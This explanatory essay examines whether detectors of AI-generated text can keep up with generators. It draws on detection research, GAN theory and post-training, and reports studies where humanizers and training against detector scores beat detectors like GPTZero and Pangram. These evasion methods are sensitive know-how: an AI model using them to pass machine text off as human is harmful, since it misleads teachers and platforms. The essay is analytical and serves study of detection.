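# Can detectors of AI-generated text win an arms race against the models they detect?

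## The argument and the terms it needs

AI-text detection is the attempt to tell, usually from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Teachers want it for essays, and review sites want it for product reviews. Companies that build language models also want it, because a model trained on too much machine output gets worse. A *detector* is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written, and the *generator* is the model that produced the text. Detectors aimed at ChatGPT appeared within two months of its release in November 2022, and critics have argued ever since that detectors must lose. They reason that anyone who can use a detector can also use it to practise evading detection, and that the companies selling generators gain nothing by helping detectors. This argument has several steps, which people often fail to separate.

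### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "the cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get 40%, "floor" 15%, and thousands of others share the rest. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole document is therefore a product:

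p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

The random draw matters for detection. A program that always takes the most likely continuation produces dull, degenerate prose. A program that draws from the full list sometimes picks an odd token, and the model must then continue a text unlike those it learned from, which leads to more odd choices. Most systems therefore exclude the unlikely tokens and draw from the rest. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to some share p, such as 96%.

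Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues pointed out in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that cutting off the tail also leaves a trace. If a human writer's next token falls inside the model's top 96% of probability about 96% of the time, the chance that all 500 tokens of a human article do so is 0.96^500, or about one in 700 million. Tokens from nucleus sampling at that threshold always do. A detector that can reconstruct the generator's probabilities can look for the missing tail. Zellers and colleagues found detection hardest at a p of roughly 0.94 to 0.98, which removes enough of the tail to stop the drift but not enough to make the cut obvious.

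### Detectors that need no help from the model's maker

Some detectors are trained classifiers. A developer collects texts labelled as human or machine and trains a model to predict the label. In *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way…*, the statistician Tewari (2025) compares this to training a spam filter. OpenAI built several such classifiers to detect text from GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The simplest, described by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. It was right 74% of the time on text from the largest GPT-2, where guessing gives 50%. When OpenAI restricted the generator to choosing each token from the 40 most likely, the same classifier was right 93% of the time. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model that processes text in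 both directions, was right about 95% of the time.

A classifier needs samples of a generator's output but no access to the generator. But it learns whatever separates the human and AI text in its training data, which may be a quirk of those samples. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) raises this concern about current detectors, whose benchmark scores may overstate how well they do on unfamiliar subjects or newly released models.

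The other family scores how predictable a text is. The detector runs the text through a language model and records the probability of each token that actually occurs. The usual summary is perplexity, whose logarithm is the average surprise per token:

log perplexity = −(1/L) · Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

for a text of L tokens. Machine text tends to score low, since a generator mostly draws likely tokens. The first version of GPTZero, which the Princeton student Edward Tian released in January 2023, combined perplexity with "burstiness", the variation from sentence to sentence, according to an article in The Conversation from early that year.

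Such a detector doesn't need training on labelled examples, but unusual subject matter can fool it. Thorat and Caines (2025) recount in *DACTYL* how two detectors mistook a GPT-4 passage about a capybara astrophysicist for human writing. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together, so the passage looked surprising. A later method, Binoculars, divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one language model's predictions are to a second model. An odd topic raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out. Even so, predictability scores work best when the detector can use the model that wrote the text, and outsiders often don't have access to it.

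Both families work without the cooperation of the generator's maker. A watermark requires that cooperation, because it is a statistical pattern that the maker builds into the generator's word choices.

### Errors, and what a flag is worth

A detector gives each text a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. The *true positive rate* is the share of machine-written texts it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so fewer human writers are wrongly flagged but more machine-written texts go undetected. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, treat the threshold as a policy choice because a school worried about false accusations and a platform worried about spam should set it differently.

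AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of the machine-written essays and 9 of the 900 human ones. About one accused student in eleven is innocent. If students then learn to evade the detector and its true positive rate falls to 10%, it flags 10 machine-written essays and the same 9 human ones, so almost half of the accused are innocent. Evasion makes an accusation much weaker evidence of guilt, even though honest students are no more likely to be flagged than before. The same happens when machine-written essays are rare. If there were only 10 among the 1,000, the original detector would flag 9 of them and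 about 10 human essays, even with nobody evading it.

Even a small false positive rate also produces many errors when a detector checks millions of essays. By June 2023 Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to schools, had run its detector on more than 38 million student essays, and it reported a false positive rate of under 1% for whole documents. At a rate of 1%, 38 million honest essays would produce 380,000 false positives. In The Washington Post's *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That's a Big Problem For Teachers*, Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed 0.01% as the acceptable limit.

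*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a test similar to the essay example, using 642 abstracts of published papers. A Gemini model rewrote each abstract in three ways, ranging from a light polish to a new abstract based on the article alone. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, scored the rewrites before and after they went through a *humanizer*, a program that rewrites machine text so that detectors classify it as human. For papers from 2023 to 2025, Pangram missed 13.5% of the rewrites before the humanizer and 96.6% after it, while GPTZero missed 38.4% before and 96.1% after. Both true positive rates therefore fell below 4%, lower than in the made-up example.

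Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when no one had a chatbot to write them. That is reassuring, though a clean run of 306 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%, which is all the essay example needs. The same old abstracts also show how a good AUROC can mislead. In telling originals from lightly polished versions Pangram scored 0.98 and GPTZero 0.92, yet at the threshold the researchers used, the two flagged only 64% and 38% of the polished versions. (Whether a school should want those flagged at all is another matter.)

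A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found much better results for detection. On a corpus of 1,992 passages, from news to résumés, Pangram's rates of both kinds of error were close to zero, and it still detected machine text reworked by a different humanizer. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in the humanizer, the kind of writing and the date. But together they make it hard to describe a detector's resistance to evasion without specifying the evasion method.

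### The four premises

The case against detection comes down to four premises.

1. **A detector's score can train a generator.** Anyone who can run the detector can produce many texts, score them, and adjust the generator towards the ones that pass as human.
2. **The detector is fixed at release, and the generator can change afterwards.** The side that wants to evade gets the last move.
3. **The difference shrinks to nothing.** Generators imitate human writing, and as the imitation improves, the difference that detectors rely on disappears.
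4. **The makers of generators have no reason to prevent this.** Their customers want fluent, human-sounding text, and few of them pay to have it recognised.

Premise 1 is modeled on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator and a classifier train against each other, each learning from the other's mistakes.

Most of this argument had been published by 2019. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages that year because it feared misuse, and Solaiman and colleagues expected generation and detection to evolve in a "cat and mouse game". They ran a small test of premise 2 with a detector that used the original GPT-2 to score predictability and had been right 83% to 85% of the time. After they trained the generator further on Amazon reviews without changing the detector, accuracy fell to 76%, which they took as a sign that an adversary could evade "a static system". They also stated premise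 3 as a limiting case, in which detection from content would fail because a good enough generator's output "would mimic the true distribution of human text". When they published the code of their best detector, they conceded that it could help people evade detection, which is an early form of premise 1.

Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, also wrote of an "arms race" that year but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They had built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, to study how to detect such articles. The best existing classifiers distinguished Grover's articles from real ones with 73% accuracy. Grover itself, retrained as a classifier, reached 92%. Its accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was larger than the classifier and rose above 98% when the classifier was larger. Zellers and colleagues concluded that developers should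 publish strong generators because these make the best detectors. OpenAI's results partly contradict this, since RoBERTa, which has a different design from GPT-2, detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity did. Still, in 2019 the people building generators were also building detectors for them, so premise 4 would have looked odd.

It stopped looking odd after ChatGPT was released. According to The Conversation's article, the companies could not recognise their own products because their business was to make output as similar to human writing as possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of detection tools in January 2023 that "a determined person will get around them" (reported in Gizmodo's *The CEO Behind ChatGPT Says Schools Need to Get Over Their Cheating Fears*). Two months later, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave premise 3 a mathematical form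 in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proving that the best possible detector gets weaker as the statistical distance between human and machine text shrinks. By September, OpenAI had withdrawn its own classifier and was telling teachers that detectors do not work. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted that advice in *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2023) and added, "I don't think the detectors are going to win this arms race."

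The pessimists have not changed their minds since. In December 2025, Tewari argued that detectors "are unlikely to gain a lasting upper hand", because a tool has to be public to be useful and a public tool helps people evade it.

### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

If all four premises held, evaders could train against each new detector. The detector's maker could respond with a better one only while human and machine text still differed, and that difference would be vanishing. The generator's maker could restore a difference by adding a watermark, but would have no motive to. The premises therefore lead to the *strong conclusion* that detecting machine text from its content becomes impossible. Feizi, who co-wrote Sadasivan's paper, came close to saying this in The Washington Post when he advised people to "get used to the fact" that nobody will reliably tell who or what wrote a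 document.

The *weak conclusion* is that no detector stays good without constant work. It needs only the first two premises: that people can train against a detector's score, and that the detector doesn't change. Thorat and Caines accept this conclusion but are not discouraged by it. They compare detection with computer security and with the hunt for social media bots, which has continued since 2010 even though the bots keep changing. They think developers should expect to monitor a detector after release, look for its weak spots before evaders find them, and retrain it.

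The strong conclusion depends mostly on premise 3, which doesn't follow from premise 1. A text can pass a detector because it has become more like human writing, or because it exploits a weakness in that detector. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024), which used detector scores to train a generator, reports an example of the second case. When training against GPTZero was too loosely constrained, the version that fooled the detector most thoroughly wrote nonsense. A different detector can easily catch nonsense, so a run of successful evasions is weaker evidence for the strong conclusion than it looks.

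Much of the public debate has been about a third claim, that no detector will ever be perfect. Altman made a version of it in Business Insider's *CEO of ChatGPT maker responds to schools' plagiarism concerns* (2023), and *Beyond Detection* (2026) has a section on it. The claim is surely true, but it settles little. The detector in the essay example was imperfect before anyone evaded it, yet 90 of the 99 students it flagged had handed in machine-written work.

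Premise 2 also has a gap, which Brad Templeton, a reader of Schneier's blog, noticed in 2023. The generator can change after the detector's release, but an essay stays the same after a student hands it in. A student who submits an AI-generated essay therefore risks being caught by today's detector or by any later one that someone might run on the same file.

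## What adversarial training proves about a discriminator

A theorem supports premise 1. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training a generator against a classifier, and proved that under ideal conditions the generator ends up reproducing the distribution of the real data exactly, so no classifier can tell the two apart. The paper tested the method on images, and later attempts to use it for text mostly disappointed. The idea has still shaped how people think about detecting text. *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots* (Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui, 2023) calls generative adversarial networks (GANs) a common framework for an arms race between detection and evasion.

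### The two networks and their score

A GAN has two neural networks. The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers and turns it into a sample, such as an image. New random numbers give a new sample, so the network defines a probability distribution over samples, p_generator. The discriminator, D, takes a sample x, which may be real or generated, and estimates the probability that x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. For text, a sample would be a passage, and "real" would mean human-written.

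A single score measures how well the discriminator is doing:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over human passages + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated passages

The first average is highest when human passages get scores near 1, and the second is highest when generated passages get scores near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. This objective is called minimax because the aim is to find the generator that minimizes the highest V any discriminator can achieve.

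The algorithm alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the generator. With the generator held fixed, it draws a batch of real and generated samples and changes the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that raises V. Then it holds the discriminator fixed and changes the generator's weights in the direction that lowers V. Because the discriminator is a smooth function of its input, the algorithm can use calculus to find which small changes to a rejected image would raise its score, and which changes to the generator's weights would produce them.

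Goodfellow and colleagues had to adjust this scheme a little. Early in training, the generated samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and log(1 − D) barely changes when a sample changes slightly. They trained the generator to maximize log D instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger training signal early on.

### The best discriminator against a fixed generator

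Suppose the generator stays as it is. A particular passage x occurs with probability p_human(x) in human writing and p_generator(x) in the generator's output, so it contributes this much to V:

p_human(x) · log D(x) + p_generator(x) · log(1 − D(x))

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to D(x) is zero:

p_human(x) / D(x) = p_generator(x) / (1 − D(x))

Solving for D(x) gives the best discriminator:

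D*(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_generator(x))

In a mix of equal numbers of human and generated passages, D*(x) is the share of copies of x that humans wrote. Hu, Chen and Ho point out in *RADAR* that GAN training usually uses equal numbers.

Putting D* back into V shows what the generator can achieve against a discriminator that always adapts:

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_human, p_generator)

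JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The generator can therefore reduce V to its minimum, −log 4, only by matching the distribution of human writing exactly. Then p_human(x) equals p_generator(x) and D* is 1/2 for every passage, so the best discriminator does no better than chance.

### An example with one word

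Imagine a discriminator that checks only whether a passage contains a certain word. The word occurs in 1% of human passages and 5% of generated ones. When it is present,

D* = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.17

and when it is absent,

D* = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The word is good evidence of a machine when it appears, but it rarely appears, so the best discriminator with only this clue is right 52% of the time on an even mix of human and generated passages. If the generator lowers its rate to 1%, D* becomes 0.5 whether or not the word appears, and the word no longer helps tell the two apart.

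However, the generator stops at 1% only if the discriminator keeps adapting. If the discriminator stays frozen, scoring passages 0.17 with the word and 0.51 without it, the generator scores best by never using the word. A newly trained discriminator would then learn that only humans use it. If the generator did whatever scored best against this new discriminator, it would put the word in every passage, which would make its text identifiable almost every time.

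| Share of generated passages with the word | D* if present | D* if absent | Best accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.167 | 0.510 | 52% |
| 1% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.497 | 50.5% |
| 100% | 0.010 | 1.000 | 99.5% |

Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof rules out such swings by assuming that the generator changes only slightly at each step and that the discriminator returns to its optimum after each change. Real training can behave more like the bottom rows of the table. According to *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), once the discriminator gives low scores to the kind of sample the generator currently mostly produces, the generator may switch to another kind, and keep switching.

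Premise 2 of the argument against detectors holds that a detector is fixed once its maker releases it. Training against a fixed detector pushes a generator towards whatever that detector scores highest, which need not resemble human writing. The theorem predicts a match with human writing only when the discriminator is retrained after every change to the generator. So the GAN result can support premise 3 only in a contest where premise 2 is false.

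D* also assumes an even mix of human and machine-written text. If 100 of 1,000 single-passage essays are machine-written, the marked word appears in about 9 of the 900 human essays and 5 of the machine-written ones. An essay containing it is then more likely human than not, even though D* is 0.17. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that at the end point, where the generator matches the real distribution, no detector can be right more often than one that always names the more common source, whatever the mix. In this class, that detector would call every essay human and be right 90% of the time.

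### What the theorem requires

The proof assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity, so they can represent any function. It also assumes that the averages in V are exact, which would take unlimited data, and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that training the discriminator to its optimum each time would take too much computation and, on a finite set of samples, would make it overfit, or learn accidents of those samples. They took one discriminator step for each generator step because that required the least computation. Their proof also changes the probability of each sample directly, whereas real training changes a network's weights, each of which affects many samples at once.

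*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses a small example to show why a fixed number of training steps isn't enough. The example has one real point, x, one generated point, y, and a linear discriminator. To keep the two points' scores at least ε apart, the discriminator's weights must have a size of at least ε / ‖x − y‖, which grows without limit as y approaches x. But each training step changes the weights in proportion to x − y, so the steps shrink as y approaches x, and a fixed number of them eventually can't keep the scores ε apart.

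Training the discriminator for longer causes a different problem. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) found that the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better. They explain that real images fill only a thin slice of all possible pixel arrangements, generated images fill another, and the two hardly overlap. A perfect discriminator then exists, but small changes to almost any generated image leave its score at 0, so the generator can't use the score to improve. In practice, people often train the discriminator for only a few iterations before updating the generator again, as the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes.

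The discriminator inside a GAN is therefore usually not the best one available. Training stalls if it is too good.

### Fooling a limited discriminator

More surprisingly, a discriminator with limited capacity can fail to catch a generator that is far from matching the full range of human writing. For example, a generator could memorise a huge anthology of human passages and recite one at random each time. Because every passage is human-written, a discriminator that reads one passage at a time could catch this generator only by remembering what is in the anthology. Yet the generator could never produce a passage from outside it.

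In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) calculated how large an anthology of human passages a generator must draw from to match the average score that a discriminator gives real text. For a discriminator with p parameters, about p/ε² passages are enough to bring the two averages within ε of each other, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 million passages. This works because a network with p parameters can behave in only a limited number of meaningfully different ways, and a large enough random sample of human passages has an average score close to the true human average for all of them at once. Showing the discriminator more human text doesn't help, because it is limited by its capacity.

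They also proved that a generator made of a moderate number of smaller networks can defeat any discriminator of a given size, whatever the real distribution is. They noted that if human vision works like a moderately sized network, a GAN's images could look realistic to people even if the GAN hasn't learned the true distribution.

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tested whether real GANs behave this way, using the birthday paradox. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, and in general a random sample of about √N items from a collection of N probably contains a duplicate. Arora and Zhang generated batches of celebrity faces, had a program pick out the most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye. For a standard GAN, a batch of about 400 faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time. That suggests the GAN could produce roughly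 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so in the training set. The duplicates weren't copies of training images, so the GAN had not simply memorised its data. A GAN of a different design needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million distinct faces. When Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator and left the other settings alone, the number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion and then levelled off. They called this a crude first test, but the result matches what the theory predicts.

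The estimates depend on human judgments of what counts as a duplicate. Still, the method shows how a generator can fool its discriminator and remain detectable. Someone who looks at 400 of its faces can notice repeats, even though no single face reveals that it was generated.

The gap between fooling a discriminator and matching the target distribution doesn't always favour detectors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some generators are far from the target distribution even though no discriminator network of feasible size can detect the difference. The result covers networks whose scores don't change too abruptly. A school couldn't use such a difference to identify AI-generated text. The proof shows that these generators exist, but not that ordinary training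 finds them.

### Can an outside detector beat the generator's own discriminator?

In July 2023, after OpenAI withdrew its text classifier, a commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI just admitted it can't identify AI-generated text* wrote that a GAN's generator has reached its peak when its "twin discriminator" is right half the time. That is a fair summary of the theorem. A popular version of the argument goes further, claiming that no outside detector can beat the discriminator a model was trained with, because training has already removed everything a discriminator could find.

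This fails for chatbots because companies mostly train large language models by other methods, so there is no paired discriminator to beat. It is also false for GANs. Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good. Researchers sometimes evaluate GANs in a similar way. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a method that trains a new discriminator on part of a held-out set of real images, then tests it on the rest and on newly generated images.

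The geometric explanation for Arjovsky and Bottou's result doesn't directly apply to text. A language model that draws from its full list of tokens gives every possible passage some probability, so human and machine text overlap, and no theorem guarantees a perfect detector. But an outside detector can have advantages that don't depend on geometry.

An outside detector can be larger than the discriminator used to train a generator, and size can matter a lot. Aczel and colleagues trained detectors of several sizes on the output of the same image generators. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a network with about 40,000 parameters was right 57.7% of the time, little better than guessing. A similar network with 520,000 parameters reached 97.7%, and one with 11 million, already trained on other images, reached 99.9%. The largest detector scored at least 93.8% on all 19 of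 their datasets. The generators were diffusion models, which have no discriminator, so the experiment can't compare an outside detector with one built like the generator's discriminator. But it shows that one small detector's failure is little evidence that others will fail. Aczel and colleagues still expect detectors to lose eventually, as generated images come closer to matching real ones perfectly.

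An outside detector can also use different features. When Aczel and colleagues gave their smallest network the frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image instead of its pixels, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 98.5%. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) traced one such clue to the way many GANs enlarge a small image, which leaves repeated copies of a pattern in the frequency spectrum. Zhang and colleagues simulated this step and trained a classifier on the results. It detected images from popular GANs even though its training data included none of their images. The missing tail that Zellers and colleagues described is a similar clue in text.

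More human data can also help, if the detector is large enough to use it. An outside detector can also read more of the output than the discriminator did. A discriminator that checks single paragraphs does not train the generator to avoid contradictions that are three pages apart. In Aczel and colleagues' tests on medical scans, all the detectors became very accurate when the images grew from 32 to 128 pixels on a side, because the generator reproduced the finer detail poorly.

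A defender of the popular version could reply that any better detector becomes the next training signal. Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, tried one round of this. They took a GAN that produced faces and trained it further to make a particular outside classifier label its images real. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to below 65%, though part of the drop came from its fixed threshold, since its ranking of the images suffered less. They then trained a second classifier on the altered generator's images, and accuracy recovered. The new classifier relied less on backgrounds and more on facial features, and it could still identify fakes from textured areas such as hair. Premise 1 held in this experiment, but beating the first classifier did not make the faces indistinguishable from real ones. Because the experiment ran for only one round, it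 can't show where a longer contest would end.

Outside detectors sometimes fail too. *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (2021) warns that performance drops sharply when images are distorted or don't match the detector's training data. For text, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues report that they further trained a small version of GPT-2 on the same human texts that a detector used as its reference. A newly trained detector of similar size then could not learn to tell the model's output from human text.

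A recent theoretical result also favors generators. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies recurrent networks, an older type of language model, trained only to predict the next token. It proves that a large enough model can continue a document so well that no detector of limited size, reading the next k tokens, can distinguish the continuation from the original. A detector that is larger or reads further than the guarantee allows may still succeed. But the required model size grows only polynomially with k, so a generator's maker could extend the guarantee to longer passages without an exponential increase in size.

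## How language models are trained instead

Companies train large language models in two stages, rather than against a discriminator. They first train a model to predict the next token of existing text, which produces a *base model* and makes its text more like human writing. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, but also moves its text away from human writing, towards a style that detectors can learn. Researchers have tried to build GANs for text, and the reasons those GANs failed help explain why next-token training became the standard method.

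### Why GANs did not work for text

GAN training depends on small changes to the output, such as making a pixel slightly darker. But a generator that has written "cat" can't make the word 1% more like "dog". It draws each token from a list, so calculus can't be used to work out how a small change in the weights would alter the token drawn. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes this obstacle and a second one, which is that the discriminator scores a finished passage, and that score gives little indication of which words lowered it.

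Their workaround was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In SeqGAN, each token is an action, and the reward is the discriminator's estimate that the finished passage is human. To value a token in the middle of a passage, the program completes the passage N times at random from that point and averages the scores:

value of a token ≈ (1/N) · Σ D(completed passage)

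Training then raises the probability of tokens with high values. This method needs only the discriminator's score, not access to its inner workings. Yu and colleagues still began with ordinary next-token training, then added the adversarial phase. They reported better results than next-token training alone on artificial data, poems, political speeches and music, and many variants of the method followed.

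*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this progress came from flawed tests. Most measured sample quality and ignored diversity, so a generator that only repeated one good sentence could get a perfect score. An ordinary language model can also trade diversity for quality if its user lowers the *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even more likely. On the artificial-data test, where lower scores are better, SeqGAN had scored 8.74 and the best of three successors 6.91. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1 and 5.50 at 0.4. Near zero it scored 4.58, even though it wrote the same sequence again and again.

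Caccia and colleagues therefore compared the methods across a range of temperatures, measuring quality and diversity together. Next-token training did better than the GANs at every level of diversity, even though they gave their own GAN 300 tuning trials and the next-token model a sixth as many. The best GANs had a lot of next-token training followed by an adversarial phase with a very small step size, so the adversarial phase barely changed them.

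A later design, *InitialGAN* (2022), beat next-token training without using it as a first stage, but its generator had to write its own text one token at a time during training. A transformer, the design behind current language models, can learn from all the tokens of a human document in parallel. This difference made text GANs too slow to train on large datasets, which turned out to matter a great deal.

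### Next-token training has the same target

Not being GANs doesn't exempt language models from the GAN theorem. In *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue that next-token training is a more direct way to pursue the same goal as GAN training.

Next-token training makes the human text in the training data as probable as possible under the model. With enough data, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

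KL(p_human, p_generator) = Σ p_human(x) · log [p_human(x) / p_generator(x)]

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Now consider a simple model with one adjustable weight, θᵢ, for each feature fᵢ of a passage. A feature might be 1 if the passage contains a certain word and 0 otherwise. The model gives passage x a probability proportional to exp(Σ θᵢ fᵢ(x)), and the slope of the divergence with respect to one weight is

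∂KL/∂θᵢ = average of fᵢ over generated passages − average of fᵢ over human passages

The right-hand side measures how useful the feature would be to a detector. In the earlier example, one word occurred in 5% of generated passages and 1% of human ones, so the slope is 0.04. Training lowers the word's weight until the two rates match, and it adjusts the weight of every other feature in the model in the same way. A GAN would also make the rates match, but only after training a discriminator to detect the word.

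Alvarez-Melis and colleagues extend the result to more general models, but only if the generator and the detector have similar power. Their example of a weak generator is a model of human ages that can only spread probability evenly from 0 to some maximum. The next-token training objective would set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any lower maximum would give that person's age zero probability. About 17% of the people the model generated would then be over 100, which is obviously too many. A model can therefore do as well as its design allows on the training objective and still be easy to detect.

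This limit is much looser for a large language model. Base models would therefore become more like human writers as they improved even if nobody had built a detector. This gives some support to premise 3, that the difference between human and machine text shrinks to nothing.

### GPT-2 against BERT

Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, whose GPT-2 defeated a new detector after further training on human texts, also tested GPT-2 with less of that training or none. Their experiment therefore compares next-token training with adversarial training on a small scale. The generator was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was BERT, a text classifier with 110 million. The human texts were image captions and news sentences, which GPT-2 continued from their first five tokens. BERT trained on labelled human and machine samples, and GPT-2 then trained on BERT's scores.

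The outcome depended on how much next-token training GPT-2 had first received on the same kind of human text:

| GPT-2 before the contest | BERT's accuracy | GPT-2's attempt to evade BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the captions | No better than guessing | Not needed |
| Not tuned | About 90% | Failed |
| Tuned on 30% of the captions and news | 88% | Succeeded, but the text degenerated |

Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues present this as a potent attack on detectors, but next-token training on the right texts defeated BERT while keeping the captions readable. The adversarial phase achieved nothing in one case and ruined the text in another. They had also tried putting GPT-2 into an existing text GAN. By the third pass through the data, GPT-2 gave "a" a 99% chance of being the second token of a caption, and it soon wrote strings of "a".

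The result in the first row also depended on the generated captions matching the real ones in length. When the lengths differed, BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100%, so a discriminator that had seemed unable to tell the captions apart could still use a very crude clue. The evader also needs the human texts that the detector's maker used, and the researchers thought an evader was unlikely to have them for most detectors in use. Both models are tiny by present standards, and the adversarial training was unstable, so the second and third rows provide little evidence of what better methods could do.

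### Post-training changes the target

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training makes it answer. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. SeqGAN also trains a generator on a second model's scores, but its discriminator estimates whether a person wrote the text rather than whether a person would like it.

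The usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(p_tuned, p_base)

where the second term penalises the tuned model for moving away from the base model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is

p_tuned(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for text x and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1 and two equally likely phrasings differ in reward by one point, the better-rewarded phrasing becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Unless every text earns the same reward, the tuned model must differ from the base model. Even if the base model had matched human writing perfectly, its tuned version would overproduce the kinds of text that raters like.

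Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, turned this equation into a detector. They take a tuned model and its base model, both publicly available, and add up the log of the ratio of their probabilities over a text's tokens:

score(x) = Σ log [p_tuned(xᵢ | earlier tokens) / p_base(xᵢ | earlier tokens)]

A token with a probability of 3% under the tuned model and 1% under the base model adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the score. Small amounts like this add up over a few hundred tokens. The method doesn't need labelled examples or knowledge of which model wrote the text.

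Using a pair of Llama models with only a billion parameters each, the method averaged 91.8 out of 100 across a detection benchmark's tasks. Binoculars averaged 87.7 with the same pair, and simple predictability averaged 77.5. The test texts came from models by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, so Meta's post-training had apparently moved its model in a direction that other companies' models shared. With two of Google's Gemma models instead, the method's average fell to 77.1, slightly below that of Binoculars with the same pair. The method also did noticeably worse when a language model had only polished a human text. The models that generated the benchmark's texts date from 2023.

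### Detectors often miss base models

If commercial detectors rely on the effects of post-training, they should have trouble recognizing text from base models. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*. They gave base models and their tuned versions the first sentence of a passage to continue, and scored only the continuation. When Llama-3-8B's base version continued human-written sentences, GPTZero gave the results an average 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. The tuned version's continuations averaged 30.3% and 17.1%. The gap was similar for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and for both models when the opening sentence was machine-written.

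A further experiment suggests that post-training is the cause. Xu and colleagues trained the tuned models again on ordinary web text, using the plain next-token objective and no detector. This restored much of the lost resemblance to human writing.

Post-training seems to leave a mark on a model's text that goes beyond a few overused words. Xu and colleagues also trained base models to rewrite machine text. With repeated rewriting, both detectors increasingly classified the text as human, though it lost some of its meaning. The method worked much less well when they trained only the final layer, which turns a model's internal state into token probabilities. Training that layer should have been enough if the mark were only a few overused words.

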